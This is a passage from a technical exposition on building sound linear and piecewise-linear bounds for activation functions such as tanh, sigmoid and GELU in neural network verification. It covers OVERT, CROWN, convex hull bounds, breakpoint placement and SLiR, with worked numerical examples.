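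The integral of tanh from 0 to π/2 is ln(cosh(π/2)), or 0.9200. The area under the two tangents is 0.9797, so the area between them and the curve is 0.0598. The area between the curve and the two chords on the left half is 0.0446. The total area between the upper bound and the curve is therefore 0.1044, and by symmetry the same is true of the lower bound. The area between the two bounds is about 0.21.

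With one subinterval per region, the method of Kofnov and colleagues gives almost the same result. Its tangents are identical, but its chord breakpoint is at the midpoint, −0.785, instead of −0.767. The largest chord gap rises from 0.044 to 0.046, and the total area increases by 0.0002. Using two equal subintervals per region adds a tangent at π/4 and reduces the largest gap on the tangent side from 0.133 to 0.038.

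Kofnov and colleagues then rewrite each bound as a small ReLU network, with one ReLU for each change of slope. To three decimals, the upper bound in OVERT's example becomes

−0.917 + 0.338·ReLU(z + 1.571) + 0.503·ReLU(z + 0.767) + 0.159·ReLU(z) − 0.841·ReLU(z − 0.794).

Each ReLU term is zero to the left of its breakpoint and changes the slope to the right. For example, the last term reduces the slope from 1 to 0.159 once z exceeds 0.794.

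Sidrane and colleagues also bound sine over the same range for their pendulum example. The tangents at 0 and π/2 are the lines z and 1, which cross at (1, 1). The chord breakpoint is at −0.881, where the slope of sine is 2/π. OVERT then moves the upper bound up and the lower bound down by a small margin to guard against rounding errors, so the upper bound is 1.01 at the crossing.

### When a breakpoint is in the wrong place

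OVERT finds its breakpoints numerically, and the solver can stop before reaching the best positions. The chord bound stays sound even then, because moving a breakpoint along the curve only gives different valid chords. If the solver returned −0.9 instead of −0.767 in the tanh example, the largest gap between chord and curve would grow from 0.044 to 0.064.

However, the height must change with the breakpoint. If the software moved the breakpoint to −0.6 but kept the old height of −0.645, the upper bound would be below the curve, whose height there is −0.537.

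A misplaced breakpoint on the tangent side can make the combined bound discontinuous. Suppose the solver returns 0.7 instead of 0.794. Both tangents are still valid upper bounds, but the combined bound jumps at 0.7 because the tangent at 0 has height 0.7 there and the tangent at π/2 has height 0.779.

OVERT removes the jump by using the higher of the two heights at the breakpoint. The left piece then runs from (0, 0) to (0.7, 0.779), and the right piece is unchanged. The new left piece starts at the same point as the old one and ends higher, so it is still an upper bound. The change increases the area between the two right-hand pieces and the curve from 0.060 to 0.091.

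Taking the lower height would be unsound because the upper bound would fall below the curve. The right piece would run from (0.7, 0.7) to (1.571, 0.917), and at z = 1.3 its height would be 0.850, while the curve is at 0.862. For a lower bound on a convex region, OVERT instead takes the lower of the two heights.

This tolerance applies to breakpoints inside a region, but not to the cuts between regions. Suppose a verifier cut tanh at 0.1 instead of 0 and treated everything to the left as convex. OVERT's lower bound would then end with the tangent at 0.1, which at z = 0 has a height of about 0.0007. The curve's height there is 0, so the lower bound would be false. Even an error this small would make the method unsound, so Sidrane and colleagues suggest a root finder with guaranteed intervals for functions whose inflection points are not already known.

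The same repair could also replace the tangents at the ends of a region. In the tanh example, a verifier could divide [0, π/2] into two equal pieces, draw the midpoint tangent on each, and take the higher value wherever two pieces fail to meet, including at z = 0. This would reduce the upper bound's largest gap from 0.133 to 0.061 and the area between it and the curve from 0.104 to 0.085. But the bound would reach 0.951 at the right end, where tanh is only 0.917, so it would allow outputs that the neuron cannot produce. OVERT's upper bound is looser in the middle but ends at 0.917, apart from the rounding margin.

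## How many pieces are needed, and where should they meet?

With two pieces per region, OVERT's upper bound on tanh was up to 0.133 too high. More pieces would reduce this error, but they also increase the number of combinations the solver may have to consider. A network of n neurons with k pieces each has k^n combinations, compared with 2^n for ReLU. Ten neurons therefore have about a million combinations with four pieces each, and about a billion with eight. Solvers can usually discard most combinations in bulk, but the worst case still grows as k^n.

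Doubling the number of pieces only divides the gap by about four. A verifier reports violations that the real network does not have if it uses too few pieces, and may never finish if it uses too many. It is therefore better to optimize the placement of a fixed number of pieces before adding more.

### Where chords should meet

OVERT places its breakpoints so as to minimise the area between the bound and the curve. The area under the curve is fixed, so for chords above a convex function this means minimising the area under the chords. The area under one chord is its width times the average of its two end heights. Only two chords touch the breakpoint x_i, and the area under them is

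A = ½[f(x_{i−1}) + f(x_i)](x_i − x_{i−1}) + ½[f(x_i) + f(x_{i+1})](x_{i+1} − x_i).

Differentiating with respect to x_i gives

A′ = ½[f′(x_i)(x_{i+1} − x_{i−1}) + f(x_{i−1}) − f(x_{i+1})],

and this is zero when

f′(x_i) = (f(x_{i+1}) − f(x_{i−1})) / (x_{i+1} − x_{i−1}).

The curve's slope at each breakpoint must therefore equal the slope of the chord joining the two neighbouring breakpoints. This also follows from geometry, because adding the breakpoint cuts a triangle off the area under that chord. The triangle is largest where the curve is furthest from the chord, which is where the tangent is parallel to it. OVERT's breakpoint at −0.767 in the tanh example meets the condition, since both slopes are 0.584.

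Sidrane and colleagues do not prove that a solution of these equations minimises the area, although it appeared to in their tests. *Optimising Spatial and Tonal Data for PDE-based Inpainting* (2015), a paper on image compression, derives the same condition and settles the case of one free breakpoint. In that case, the second derivative of the area is ½f″(x_i)(x_{i+1} − x_{i−1}), which is positive for a strictly convex function, so −0.767 is the best position.

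With two or more free breakpoints, the area is not always a convex function of their positions. The paper's counterexample is e^x on [−15, 15] with two free breakpoints. A solver can then satisfy every equation without reaching the smallest possible area. The bound is still sound, but it may be looser than necessary.

The same paper gives a simple way to solve the equations. Each breakpoint's best position depends only on its two neighbours, so the algorithm holds the odd-numbered breakpoints fixed while it moves the even-numbered ones to their best positions, and then does the reverse. No step can increase the area, and the breakpoints never change order. For exp(2x − 3) + x on [−4, 4], the area falls from 12.5 with four chords to 2.79 with eight.

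A verifier can also add breakpoints one at a time. Rote (1992), in *The Convergence Rate of the Sandwich Algorithm for Approximating Convex Functions*, studies a method that encloses a convex function between chords and tangents and repeatedly splits the piece with the largest gap. Rote compares four rules for choosing the split point, including the midpoint and the point where the tangent is parallel to the chord. With all four, the largest gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n² after n evaluations, and no method can guarantee a faster rate. Each rule can do arbitrarily badly compared with the others on some functions.

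### Where tangents should meet

For tangents above a concave function, OVERT draws each tangent at the midpoint of its piece. The area under that tangent is the piece's width times the curve's height at the midpoint. Setting the derivative of the total area to zero gives

f(p) + f′(p)(x_i − p) = f(q) + f′(q)(x_i − q),

where p is the midpoint of the piece to the left of x_i and q is the midpoint of the piece to the right. The two sides are the heights of the neighbouring tangents at x_i, so the condition for the smallest area is also the condition for the tangents to meet without a jump. Moving x_i also moves p and q, which is why OVERT needs a numerical solver. Sidrane and colleagues found a single minimum in their tests, but they leave the proof for general concave functions open.

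OVERT's bounds lose some accuracy because it draws tangents at the two ends of a region. For a parabola, an end tangent can cover only half the width that a midpoint tangent covers with the same maximum gap, so a bound with n pieces is only as accurate as n − 1 midpoint tangents. With n = 2, the largest gap is four times that of two chords of equal width, while for tanh the factor was three.

### Rules for many pieces

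When the pieces are narrow, the second derivative is nearly constant on each one, and simple formulas can replace the equations. The largest gap between the curve and a chord over a piece of width h is about |f″|h²/8, and the area between them is about |f″|h³/12. A midpoint tangent has the same largest gap and half the area, so both kinds of bound lead to the same spacing rules.

Suppose the goal is to make the largest gap as small as possible. If one piece has a larger gap than the others, narrowing it and widening its neighbours improves the result. The best arrangement therefore gives every piece the same largest gap, the condition that Liu (2024), in *Optimal breakpoint selection method for piecewise linear approximation*, uses for chords of convex or concave functions. If that gap is ε, then |f″|h²/8 = ε, so each piece has width √(8ε/|f″|). The number of pieces per unit length is the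 reciprocal of this width, and adding it up over the range gives

N ≈ ∫√|f″(x)| dx / √(8ε).

The density of pieces follows |f″|^(1/2), so a stretch with four times the curvature needs twice as many pieces per unit length.

Minimising the area leads to a different density. With n(x) pieces per unit length, each piece has width 1/n and the total area is about ∫|f″|/(12n²) dx. The number of pieces, ∫n dx, is fixed. At the optimum, adding a little density must reduce the area by the same amount everywhere, because otherwise moving pieces from one place to another would reduce the total area. The reduction per unit of added density is |f″|/(6n³), so n must be proportional to |f″|^(1/3).

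OVERT's chord condition leads to the same rule. Let h₁ and h₂ be the widths of the pieces to the left and right of a breakpoint, both close to h. Expanding the condition around the breakpoint gives

½f″·(h₂ − h₁) + ⅙f‴·h² ≈ 0.

The relative change in width from one piece to the next is therefore −⅓ times the relative change in f″, so the width is proportional to |f″|^(−1/3).

Other ways of measuring error give other exponents. *Optimal Piecewise Linear Function Approximation for GPU-based Applications* (Berjón, Gallego and colleagues, 2015) uses squared error and obtains 2/5. All three exponents are cases of a general relation in Cohen and Mirebeau's survey *Adaptive and anisotropic piecewise polynomial approximation* (2011). Berjón and colleagues also turn a density into breakpoints without solving a system of equations. They integrate the density from the left end of the range and place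 a breakpoint each time the integral grows by 1/N of its total.

These formulas can be accurate even with few pieces. *On the Algebraic Complexity of Optimal Polynomial Approximation Constants* (2026) computes the best four-piece approximation to √(1 + t²) on [0, 1], with breakpoints at 0.21, 0.44 and 0.69. The square-root rule predicts 0.21, 0.43 and 0.69.

### Equal spacing on a wide range

For z², whose curvature is the same everywhere, equally spaced breakpoints are the best choice. For tanh on a wide range they are a poor one, because nearly all the bending happens within about three units of zero. The table gives the limiting formulas for N chords on [−10, 10], with a breakpoint at 0:

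| Spacing of breakpoints | Largest gap | Area between chords and curve |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 38.5/N² | 66.7/N² |
| Density following \|f″\|^(1/2) | 1.44/N² | 19.1/N² |
| Density following \|f″\|^(1/3) | 2.39/N² | 7.92/N² |

Equal spacing makes the largest gap about 27 times as large as it needs to be, and the area about eight times as large. The choice between the other two rules matters less, but the square-root rule still makes the total area 2.4 times the minimum because it leaves the same gap in the long, nearly flat tails as in the middle.

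For a largest gap of 0.01, the formula predicts 12 chords for the square-root rule. The exact number is 14, found by working outwards from zero and extending each chord until its gap reaches 0.01. Equal spacing needs 62 chords.

The advantage of well-placed chords over equally spaced ones grows with the range. The integral of √|f″| for tanh over the whole real line is finite, about 3.39, so widening the range adds almost nothing to the number of well-placed chords needed. On [−100, 100], 14 are still enough, while equal spacing needs about 620. On a narrow range such as [0.5, 0.9], where the curvature of tanh changes little, choosing the spacing carefully has almost no benefit.

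### Published breakpoints for sigmoid and tanh

A verifier does not have to compute good breakpoints itself. Warwicker and Rebennack (2026), in *Optimal Piecewise Linear Approximations for Sigmoid, Tanh, Probability Density and Cumulative Distribution*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, publish them in an online repository and provide an R package that computes them. Their tables minimise the largest difference from the function, for the sigmoid on [−7, 7] and tanh on [−4, 4]:

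| Breakpoints, including both ends | Sigmoid, best | Sigmoid, equal spacing | tanh, best | tanh, equal spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0274 | 0.0568 | 0.0584 | 0.148 |
| 6 | 0.0108 | 0.0502 | 0.0228 | 0.102 |
| 8 | 0.00575 | 0.0392 | 0.0121 | 0.0896 |
| 12 | 0.00244 | 0.0188 | 0.00510 | 0.0486 |
| 20 | 0.000850 | 0.00640 | 0.00178 | 0.0159 |

For both functions, eight well-placed breakpoints do better than twenty equally spaced ones.

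However, the functions in this table only approximate the sigmoid and tanh. Their breakpoints can lie off the curve, and their straight pieces are above it in some places and below it in others, so a verifier that used them directly could report a false property as proved. Shifting the whole approximation up by its largest error ε gives an upper bound, and shifting it down by ε gives a lower bound, but each bound can be up to 2ε from the curve. The repository also lists upper and lower bounds.

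Because of the shift, the table overstates the benefit of better breakpoint placement for bounds. With 20 breakpoints on tanh, the best approximation is nine times as accurate as the equally spaced one. But the equally spaced errors match those of chords, which join points on the curve and need no shift where they are already bounds. Doubling the best approximation's error of 0.00178 to allow for the shift gives 0.00356, compared with 0.0159 for equal spacing, so better placement reduces the error by a factor of about 4.5. The square-root rule predicts almost the same factor for this range.

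Shifted approximations also do not meet the curve at the ends of the range. The six-breakpoint approximation to the sigmoid reaches 1.0099 at z = 7, and shifting it up by 0.0108 gives an upper bound of 1.0207 there. The sigmoid never exceeds 1, so this bound allows outputs that the sigmoid cannot produce.

Warwicker and Rebennack measure the largest error with a numerical optimiser and report it to three significant figures. A verifier should therefore shift by slightly more than the reported value and check the result.

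### Sharing a budget of pieces across a network

Adding pieces can help much more in one neuron than in another, because some approximation errors barely affect the network's output while others grow as they pass through later layers. Schwartz and colleagues divide a fixed total number of pieces among the neurons.

Their first step is to find out how much each neuron gains from extra pieces. They place a fine grid over the neuron's input range and allow breakpoints only at grid points. For any two grid points, they compute the largest distance, measured on the grid, between the activation function and the straight line joining its values there. Dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from solutions to smaller ones, then finds the best breakpoints. The smallest error achievable from grid point p to the right end with q pieces is

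E(p, q) = min over j > p of max(error of the line from p to j, E(j, q − 1)).

The algorithm, which goes back to Richard Bellman in the 1960s, searches every arrangement on the grid, so it finds the best one without first splitting the function into convex and concave regions. A single run gives the smallest error for each number of pieces.

The next step is to work out how these errors affect the output. Suppose a neuron's approximation has error e, the steepest slope of its activation function is Λ, and its input is already wrong by at most d. Its output is then wrong by at most e + Λd. The error d is at most the sum of the errors from the previous layer, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Working through all the layers gives

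output error ≤ S₁e₁ + S₂e₂ + … + Sₙeₙ,

where Sᵢ depends on the weights and slopes between neuron i and the output.

What remains is to choose one entry from each neuron's table, minimizing this sum while keeping the total number of pieces within the budget. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. The problem is NP-hard in general, but the weights here are piece counts, which are small whole numbers, so dynamic programming solves it in time proportional to the product of the budget, the number of neurons and the number of options per neuron.

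For example, suppose two neurons have S₁ = 9 and S₂ = 1, and each has an error of 0.36/p² with p pieces. If they share eight pieces, four each gives an error bound of 0.225, five for the first and three for the second gives 0.170, and six and two gives 0.180. When errors fall as 1/p², the best number of pieces grows with the cube root of S, so a neuron whose errors matter eight times as much should get only about twice as many pieces.

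The result for each neuron is a piecewise-linear function plus an error term between −e and e. This encloses the activation function, but more loosely than necessary. Where the function is convex, the chord is never below the curve, so the error term only needs to range between −e and 0.

The grid also leaves a gap in the guarantee, because the error can be larger between grid points than at them. Schwartz and colleagues prove that a correction term covers this gap. The term equals the grid spacing times the sum of the steepest slopes of the function and its approximation. They left it out of their experiments, which used 1,000 grid points, and judged the difference negligible in the cases they examined by hand. The output ranges they report are therefore not strictly proved.

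For tanh on [−4, 4] with 1,000 grid points, the correction as stated could be as large as 0.016, which is more than the 0.01 gap that 12 well-placed chords leave. A correction based on the second derivative would be much smaller, about 0.000006, using the Mh²/8 limit with h as the spacing between neighbouring grid points.

### Tests on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Schwartz and colleagues tested the method on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a separate activation function for each connection. In these networks, each function is a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves, so a ready-made table for tanh or the sigmoid does not help. The 13 networks compared had between 20 and about 22,000 trainable parameters.

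The baseline gave every activation function the same number of pieces. Both methods could use the same total number of pieces and placed the breakpoints with Bellman's algorithm, so they differed only in how they divided the pieces among the functions. The table shows the width of the proved output range for six of the networks, with an average of five pieces per function and every input between −0.01 and 0.01. For networks with several outputs, it gives the largest width among the first five outputs.

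| Task | Parameters | Interval bound propagation | Equal shares | Optimised shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two inputs | 60 | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.964 |
| Spherical harmonic | 140 | 3.722 | 3.722 | 2.573 |
| Heat equation | 420 | 1.852 | 1.852 | 1.814 |
| Function of 100 inputs | 1,010 | 0.260 | 0.259 | 0.235 |
| Knee angle from prosthesis sensors | 3,616 | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.792 |
| Weather forecast | 22,272 | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.511 |

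Optimised shares gave a narrower range on ten of the 13 networks. The median reduction across all 13 was about 6%, and the largest was 31%. One network had a single activation function, so there was nothing to share and the widths were equal. On the product and prosthesis networks, the optimised range was wider, and it was also wider than the range from interval bound propagation. The pattern was the same for inputs between −0.1 and 0.1.

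Optimised shares can do worse because the knapsack problem minimises an upper limit on the error, not the width of the output range. That limit uses each function's steepest slope over its whole input range and ignores cancellation between positive and negative weights. Schwartz and colleagues argue that the limit only needs to rank the neurons roughly correctly, and the ten narrower ranges suggest that it usually does.

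Most of the remaining width seems to come from the approximation rather than the width of the input range. When both inputs are within 0.01 of zero, their product varies by at most 0.0002, but all three methods give the product network an output range more than 0.9 wide. Making the input range ten times wider increases the optimised width only from 0.964 to 1.031. Five pieces per function are too few to prove anything precise about these networks on small input regions.

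Extra pieces generally narrowed the ranges when the shares were optimised, but many networks showed no such trend when the shares were equal. Solving times were broadly similar, as expected, because both methods give the solver the same number of pieces. Computing the tables took longer than the verification itself on the smallest networks, but took negligible time on the three largest. A user computes the tables only once per network and can reuse them for any number of properties. On a fourteenth network, with about 53,000 parameters, both methods exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds per problem for all but the smallest budgets.

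## What is lost when only one line is allowed above and one below?

On the largest network that Schwartz and colleagues tried, the solver timed out with all but the smallest budgets of pieces. The fastest verifiers avoid this problem with a single-line relaxation, which bounds the activation function with one straight line above and one below over the whole pre-activation range. This leaves no combinations of pieces to search, but the strip between the two lines is wider than the strip between bounds made of several pieces.

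### Why one line per side is fast

Suppose an output is 3·tanh(a) − 2·tanh(b). To bound it from above, a verifier replaces tanh(a) with its upper line and tanh(b), which has a negative weight, with its lower line. The result is a linear function of a and b. Because a and b are weighted sums of earlier neurons' outputs, the verifier can repeat this step layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. The next section explains this process, called back-substitution. If each bound had four pieces instead of one, this expression would have 16 linear versions, one for each pair of pieces.

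Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which uses one line above and one below for ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and arctan. For a network with m layers of n neurons each, its running time grows as m²n³. CROWN makes a pass back through the network for every layer, because each layer's lines depend on its pre-activation ranges. Each pass needs up to m products of n × n matrices, and each product takes about n³ steps. On one processor core, CROWN handled networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute, while Reluplex, which finds exact answers, could take several hours on 300 neurons. CROWN took only about 20% longer with smooth activation functions than with ReLU.

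*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* states that, under mild conditions, back-substitution gives the same bound as a linear-programming solver using the same two lines per neuron. The quality of the bound therefore depends on the choice of lines.

### CROWN's lines for S-shaped functions

The sigmoid, tanh and arctan are all convex below zero and concave above it, so CROWN uses the same three cases for each of them:

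| Pre-activation range | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0, concave | tangent at any point of the range | chord |
| u ≤ 0, convex | chord | tangent at any point of the range |
| l < 0 < u, mixed | line from (l, σ(l)) that touches the curve at some d ≥ 0, or the chord if d ≥ u | line from (u, σ(u)) that touches the curve at some d ≤ 0, or the chord if d ≤ l |

The first two rows are the chord-and-tangent rule. In the third, the upper line has to be a tangent at d that also passes through the left end of the curve. The tangent at d has height σ(d) + σ′(d)(z − d). Setting z = l and requiring the height to be σ(l) gives

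σ′(d) = (σ(d) − σ(l)) / (d − l).

The curve's slope at d must equal the slope of the chord from l to d. The resulting line is above the curve to the right of zero because it is tangent to the concave part. To the left of zero, the line meets the curve at l and is at or above it at 0, so it is at or above the chord between those two points. That chord is above the convex part of the curve.

The equation has no simple formula for d, but it has exactly one positive solution. Consider

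F(d) = σ′(d)(d − l) − [σ(d) − σ(l)].

F is positive at d = 0 because the curve steepens from l to 0, so its slope at 0 exceeds the slope of the chord. For d > 0, the derivative of F is σ″(d)(d − l), which is negative, and F is negative for large d. A binary search can therefore find the solution. Since u doesn't appear in the equation, a verifier can also tabulate d in advance for many values of l.

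If the search for d stops early, it must return a value no larger than the exact one. CROWN draws the line from (l, σ(l)) with slope σ′(d), so a d that is too small gives a steeper line that is still an upper bound, while a d that is too large gives a line that cuts through the curve.

When d is greater than u, the tangent line at d is still a valid upper bound, but the chord is lower. For tanh on [−2, 0.5], d is about 0.77. At z = 0.5, the tangent line has height 0.490, while the chord meets the curve at 0.462.

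### The cost for tanh

On [−π/2, π/2], the range that OVERT covered with four pieces per side, the equation gives d ≈ 0.654 and a slope of 0.670. With safe rounding, the two lines are

0.671z − 0.137 ≤ tanh(z) ≤ 0.671z + 0.137.

The upper and lower lines are parallel because the range is symmetric. The unrounded lines are 0.272 apart, so the area between them is 0.272 × π, or about 0.85. The four-piece envelope has an area of about 0.21.

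No other pair of single lines does better by this measure. As with the midpoint tangent, the area under a straight line depends only on its height at the midpoint of the range, here 0. Any upper line must be at or above the curve at both l and d, so at 0 it must be at least as high as the segment joining the points on the curve at l and d. CROWN's line follows that segment.

The lines also allow impossible outputs. At z = π/2 the upper line has height 1.189, but tanh is 0.917 there and never reaches 1. If the binary search stopped early at d = 0.70, the upper line would not be a valid bound, because it would fall below tanh by up to 0.08.

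CROWN's rule for mixed ranges can give much looser bounds on a lopsided range. For tanh on [−0.5, 4], d is only about 0.24 and the slope is 0.943, so the upper line rises to 3.78 at z = 4. Every tangent touching the curve between d and u is also a valid upper line, because moving the touching point to the right raises the tangent's height at l and the earlier argument still applies. The tangent at the midpoint, 1.75, reaches only 1.20 at z = 4 and reduces the area between line and curve from 4.28 to 1.05. Zhang, Weng and colleagues point out that many valid lines exist besides those in their table.

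### How much of the loss comes from straightness, and how much from convexity

A verifier could use more than one line per side and still avoid splitting into cases if it required the neuron's output to be below all the upper lines and above all the lower ones. The tightest bounds it could get this way are the convex hull bounds, which consist of the tightest concave upper bound and the tightest convex lower bound.

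For an S-shaped function on a mixed range, the upper hull bound follows CROWN's line from l to d and then the curve itself from d to u. If d ≥ u, the bound is the chord from l to u. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) proves this for the sigmoid. The bound is concave because its slope is constant up to d and then falls, with no jump where the two parts meet. No concave upper bound can be lower, because it must lie on or above the segment joining the curve's points at l and d, and on or above the curve beyond d. The lower hull bound is built the same way from the right end.

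For tanh on [−π/2, π/2], the three kinds of bounds compare as follows:

| Bounds | Area between them | Highest output allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One line per side | 0.85 | 1.189 |
| Convex hull bounds | 0.68 | 0.917 |
| Four pieces per side (OVERT) | 0.21 | 0.917 |

Switching from single lines to the convex hull removes 0.18 of the area, and switching from the hull to OVERT's envelope removes another 0.47. So almost three quarters of the difference between single lines and four pieces comes from keeping the region convex, and adding lines can't remove that part. A verifier has to either allow a non-convex region, which creates separate cases to check, or split the ranges into narrower ones during the search.

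Given the same pre-activation ranges, hull bounds never give a looser result for the network than single lines, because the hull lies inside the strip between any valid pair of lines. But they take longer to use, because the verifier has to run an iterative optimiser instead of making one pass through the network. De Palma and colleagues describe a common compromise, which is to compute the ranges inside the network with single lines and use the slower relaxation only for the final output.

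### Lines for GELU and SiLU

GELU changes curvature twice, at −√2 and √2, so it needs more cases than the S-shaped functions. Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber (2022) derive the convex hull bounds for both GELU and SiLU in *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions*. They aim to find guaranteed optima of engineering models that contain neural networks, and they warn against bounding such functions by combining bounds on their parts, because this ignores that the parts share the same input. On [−1, 1], for example, SiLU's factors z and σ(z) lie in [−1, 1] and [0.268, 0.732], so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.732, although SiLU never falls below −0.279.

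The upper line is easy to choose when the range from l to u contains zero, because the chord is always a valid upper bound. GELU is zΦ(z), where Φ is increasing. For z between 0 and u, zΦ(z) is therefore at most zΦ(u), which is the line from the origin to the right end of the curve. For z between l and 0, multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality, so zΦ(z) is at most zΦ(l), the line from the left end to the origin. The slope rises from Φ(l) to Φ(u) at the origin, so these two segments form a convex path, and the chord from l to u lies on or above it. The same argument applies to any function that is z times an increasing function, including SiLU.

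Combining this with the curvature gives the following lines for GELU:

| Pre-activation range | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| within [−√2, √2] | chord | any tangent |
| entirely below −√2 or above √2 | any tangent | chord |
| contains √2 but not −√2 | chord if l ≤ 0; otherwise the line from the left end that touches the curve beyond √2 | line from the right end that touches the curve before √2 |
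| contains −√2 but not √2 | chord if u ≥ 0; otherwise the line from the right end that touches the curve before −√2 | line from the left end that touches the curve beyond −√2 |
| contains both | chord | tangent at a suitable point of the middle region, such as 0 |

As with tanh, the chord replaces a touching line whose touching point falls outside the range.

In the last row, a tangent is suitable if it also stays below the curve at both ends of the range. On [−3, 3], this holds for touching points between about −0.976 and 0.976. The tangent at 0 is the line 0.5z, and it leaves the smallest area between the two lines, about 9.0. But it allows outputs down to −1.5, although GELU never falls below about −0.170. The tangent at GELU's lowest point is flat, so it excludes all outputs below that minimum, but it increases the area to 10.0.

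Ranges for GELU neurons also matter outside safety proofs. Kern and colleagues convert networks to run on encrypted data, which requires replacing each activation function with a polynomial that is accurate only on a fixed range. Designers usually estimate these ranges from sample inputs. In one image classifier, Kern and colleagues found that about 47% of ordinary inputs could be altered slightly to push a neuron out of its estimated range and ruin the output, a failure that proved ranges prevent.

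### Why the smallest area can give a worse proof

Many verifiers choose the lines with the smallest area between them at each neuron. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, give an example where this choice makes the proof fail. Their network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two sigmoid neurons. The bounds they report correspond to the output

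y = 7σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂),

and the property to prove is that y is always positive. The true range of y is about 0.334 to 5.666, so the property holds.

Both neurons have the range [−2, 2]. The lines with the smallest area are CROWN's, which are roughly 0.204z + 0.527 and 0.204z + 0.472. The alternative is to use the tangents at the ends of the range, with the upper line touching at 2 and the lower line touching at −2. The area between these tangents is about six times as large, but they complete the proof:

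| Lines for σ(x₁ + x₂) | Lines for σ(x₁ − x₂) | Proved range of y |
|---|---|---|
| smallest area | smallest area | −0.079 to 6.073 |
| end tangents | end tangents | 0.164 to 5.836 |
| end tangents | smallest area | 0.307 to 5.693 |

(For the second row, the paper prints 0.177 to 5.817, which is slightly too narrow. The range in the table uses unrounded tangents.)

The output is smallest when both inputs are −1. The first neuron's weighted sum is then −2, at the end of its range, and the second neuron's is 0, in the middle. For the first neuron, the smallest-area lower line is 0.055 too low at −2, and the weight of 7 increases this error to 0.386, while the end tangent has no error there. For the second neuron, the smallest-area upper line is 0.027 too high at 0, while the end tangent is 0.171 too high. The best combination therefore uses the end tangent for the first neuron and the smallest-area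 line for the second. Minimizing area gives errors equal importance across the range, but the bound on the network depends on the errors at particular points and the weights that multiply them.

No single rule was best in tests on larger networks either. Zhang, Wu and colleagues compared three verifiers on 20 sigmoid networks by the size of the input change that each could prove harmless, averaged over 100 images. On input ranges where the sigmoid curves only one way, VeriNet uses the tangent at the midpoint, which minimises the area between the bounds, and DeepCert uses the tangent parallel to the chord. VeriNet did better on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other seven, but their averages never differed by more than about 3%. The third verifier, RobustVerifier, came last on all 20.

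A fixed rule is provably best when every weight after the first layer is non-negative and each input's weights in the first layer all have the same sign. All neurons then reach their highest values at the same corner of the input box, and their lowest values at the opposite corner. Only the ends of each range matter, so the best upper line meets the curve at u and the best lower line meets it at l. NeWise, a tool by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, uses such lines. On these networks, the input changes it proves harmless are up to 251% larger than those of the other tools.

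Most networks have weights of both signs. With one hidden layer, a gradient search over the touching points can still find the best lines, and this search produced the last row of the table. With more layers, the lines chosen for one layer change the ranges of the next, and the search may stop at a combination that isn't the best possible.

Searching for better lines can help even if it doesn't find the best ones, because any valid lines give a sound bound. α-CROWN, a successor to CROWN, starts from reasonable lines and adjusts them by gradient descent to tighten the bound on the network's output. It is the basis of α,β-CROWN, which won the neural network verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

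### Choosing the slope first and shifting the line

To adjust lines in this way, a verifier needs a rule that produces a valid line at every step. α-CROWN has hand-made rules for some activation functions, including GELU, and breaks other functions into simpler operations. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* replaces these rules with a method called SLiR, which works for almost any activation function. It picks a slope m and shifts the line up just far enough:

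upper line = mz + b, where b is the maximum of f(z) − mz over [l, u].

If b is the maximum of f(z) − mz over the range, then f(z) can't exceed mz + b anywhere in it, whatever m is. Using the minimum instead gives a lower line. The gradient search can therefore change m freely, and the bounds stay sound even if the search fails.

When the slope equation f′(z) = m has a formula for its solutions, finding b takes only a few evaluations. The maximum must occur at l, at u, or at a point where the slope of f is m. For tanh, f′(z) = 1 − tanh²(z), so those points are

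z = ±artanh(√(1 − m)),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The paper's main text prints arctan instead, the inverse of the tangent function, although its appendix has the correct formula. The difference matters for soundness. On [−π/2, π/2] with m = 0.5, the correct points are ±0.881, and b is 0.266. With arctan they would be ±0.615, and b would be 0.240, which puts the line 0.026 below the curve at z = 0.881.

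At m = 0.670, the values at the left end and at z = 0.654 are equal, so the line touches the curve in both places. This is CROWN's line, which SLiR can reach without a special case for mixed ranges.

The useful slopes for an upper line are those of the upper hull bound, which here run from 0.159, the slope of tanh at π/2, to 0.670. The paper proves that for any upper line with a slope outside this interval, there is a lower line that is still an upper bound and has a slope at one end of the interval. For example, the line with slope m = 0.8 touches tanh only at the left end and lies above CROWN's line everywhere else. SLiR estimates the interval from sampled points and searches only within it. The lines remain valid bounds even if a poor estimate makes them looser.

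### Building the envelope once

For GELU, the equation f′(z) = m has no simple solution. Older tools for general activation functions check every line separately. LinSyn fits a line to sampled points and then uses a solver to check that the line is valid. SOL combines sampling with a limit on the function's slope. Repeating such checks for every neuron at every step of the gradient search would take too long.

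SLiR instead builds a piecewise-linear envelope of the activation function once, before the search begins:

1. It approximates the function with chords, making each as long as possible while keeping the error near 0.0001. This step uses ordinary numerical routines and guarantees nothing.
2. For each chord, it computes a proved limit on how far the function rises above the chord, and shifts the chord up by that amount. It shifts another copy down for the lower envelope.
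3. For any slope m, it then finds b from the envelope instead of the function. Each piece is straight, so the largest value of the envelope minus mz must be at the end of a piece.

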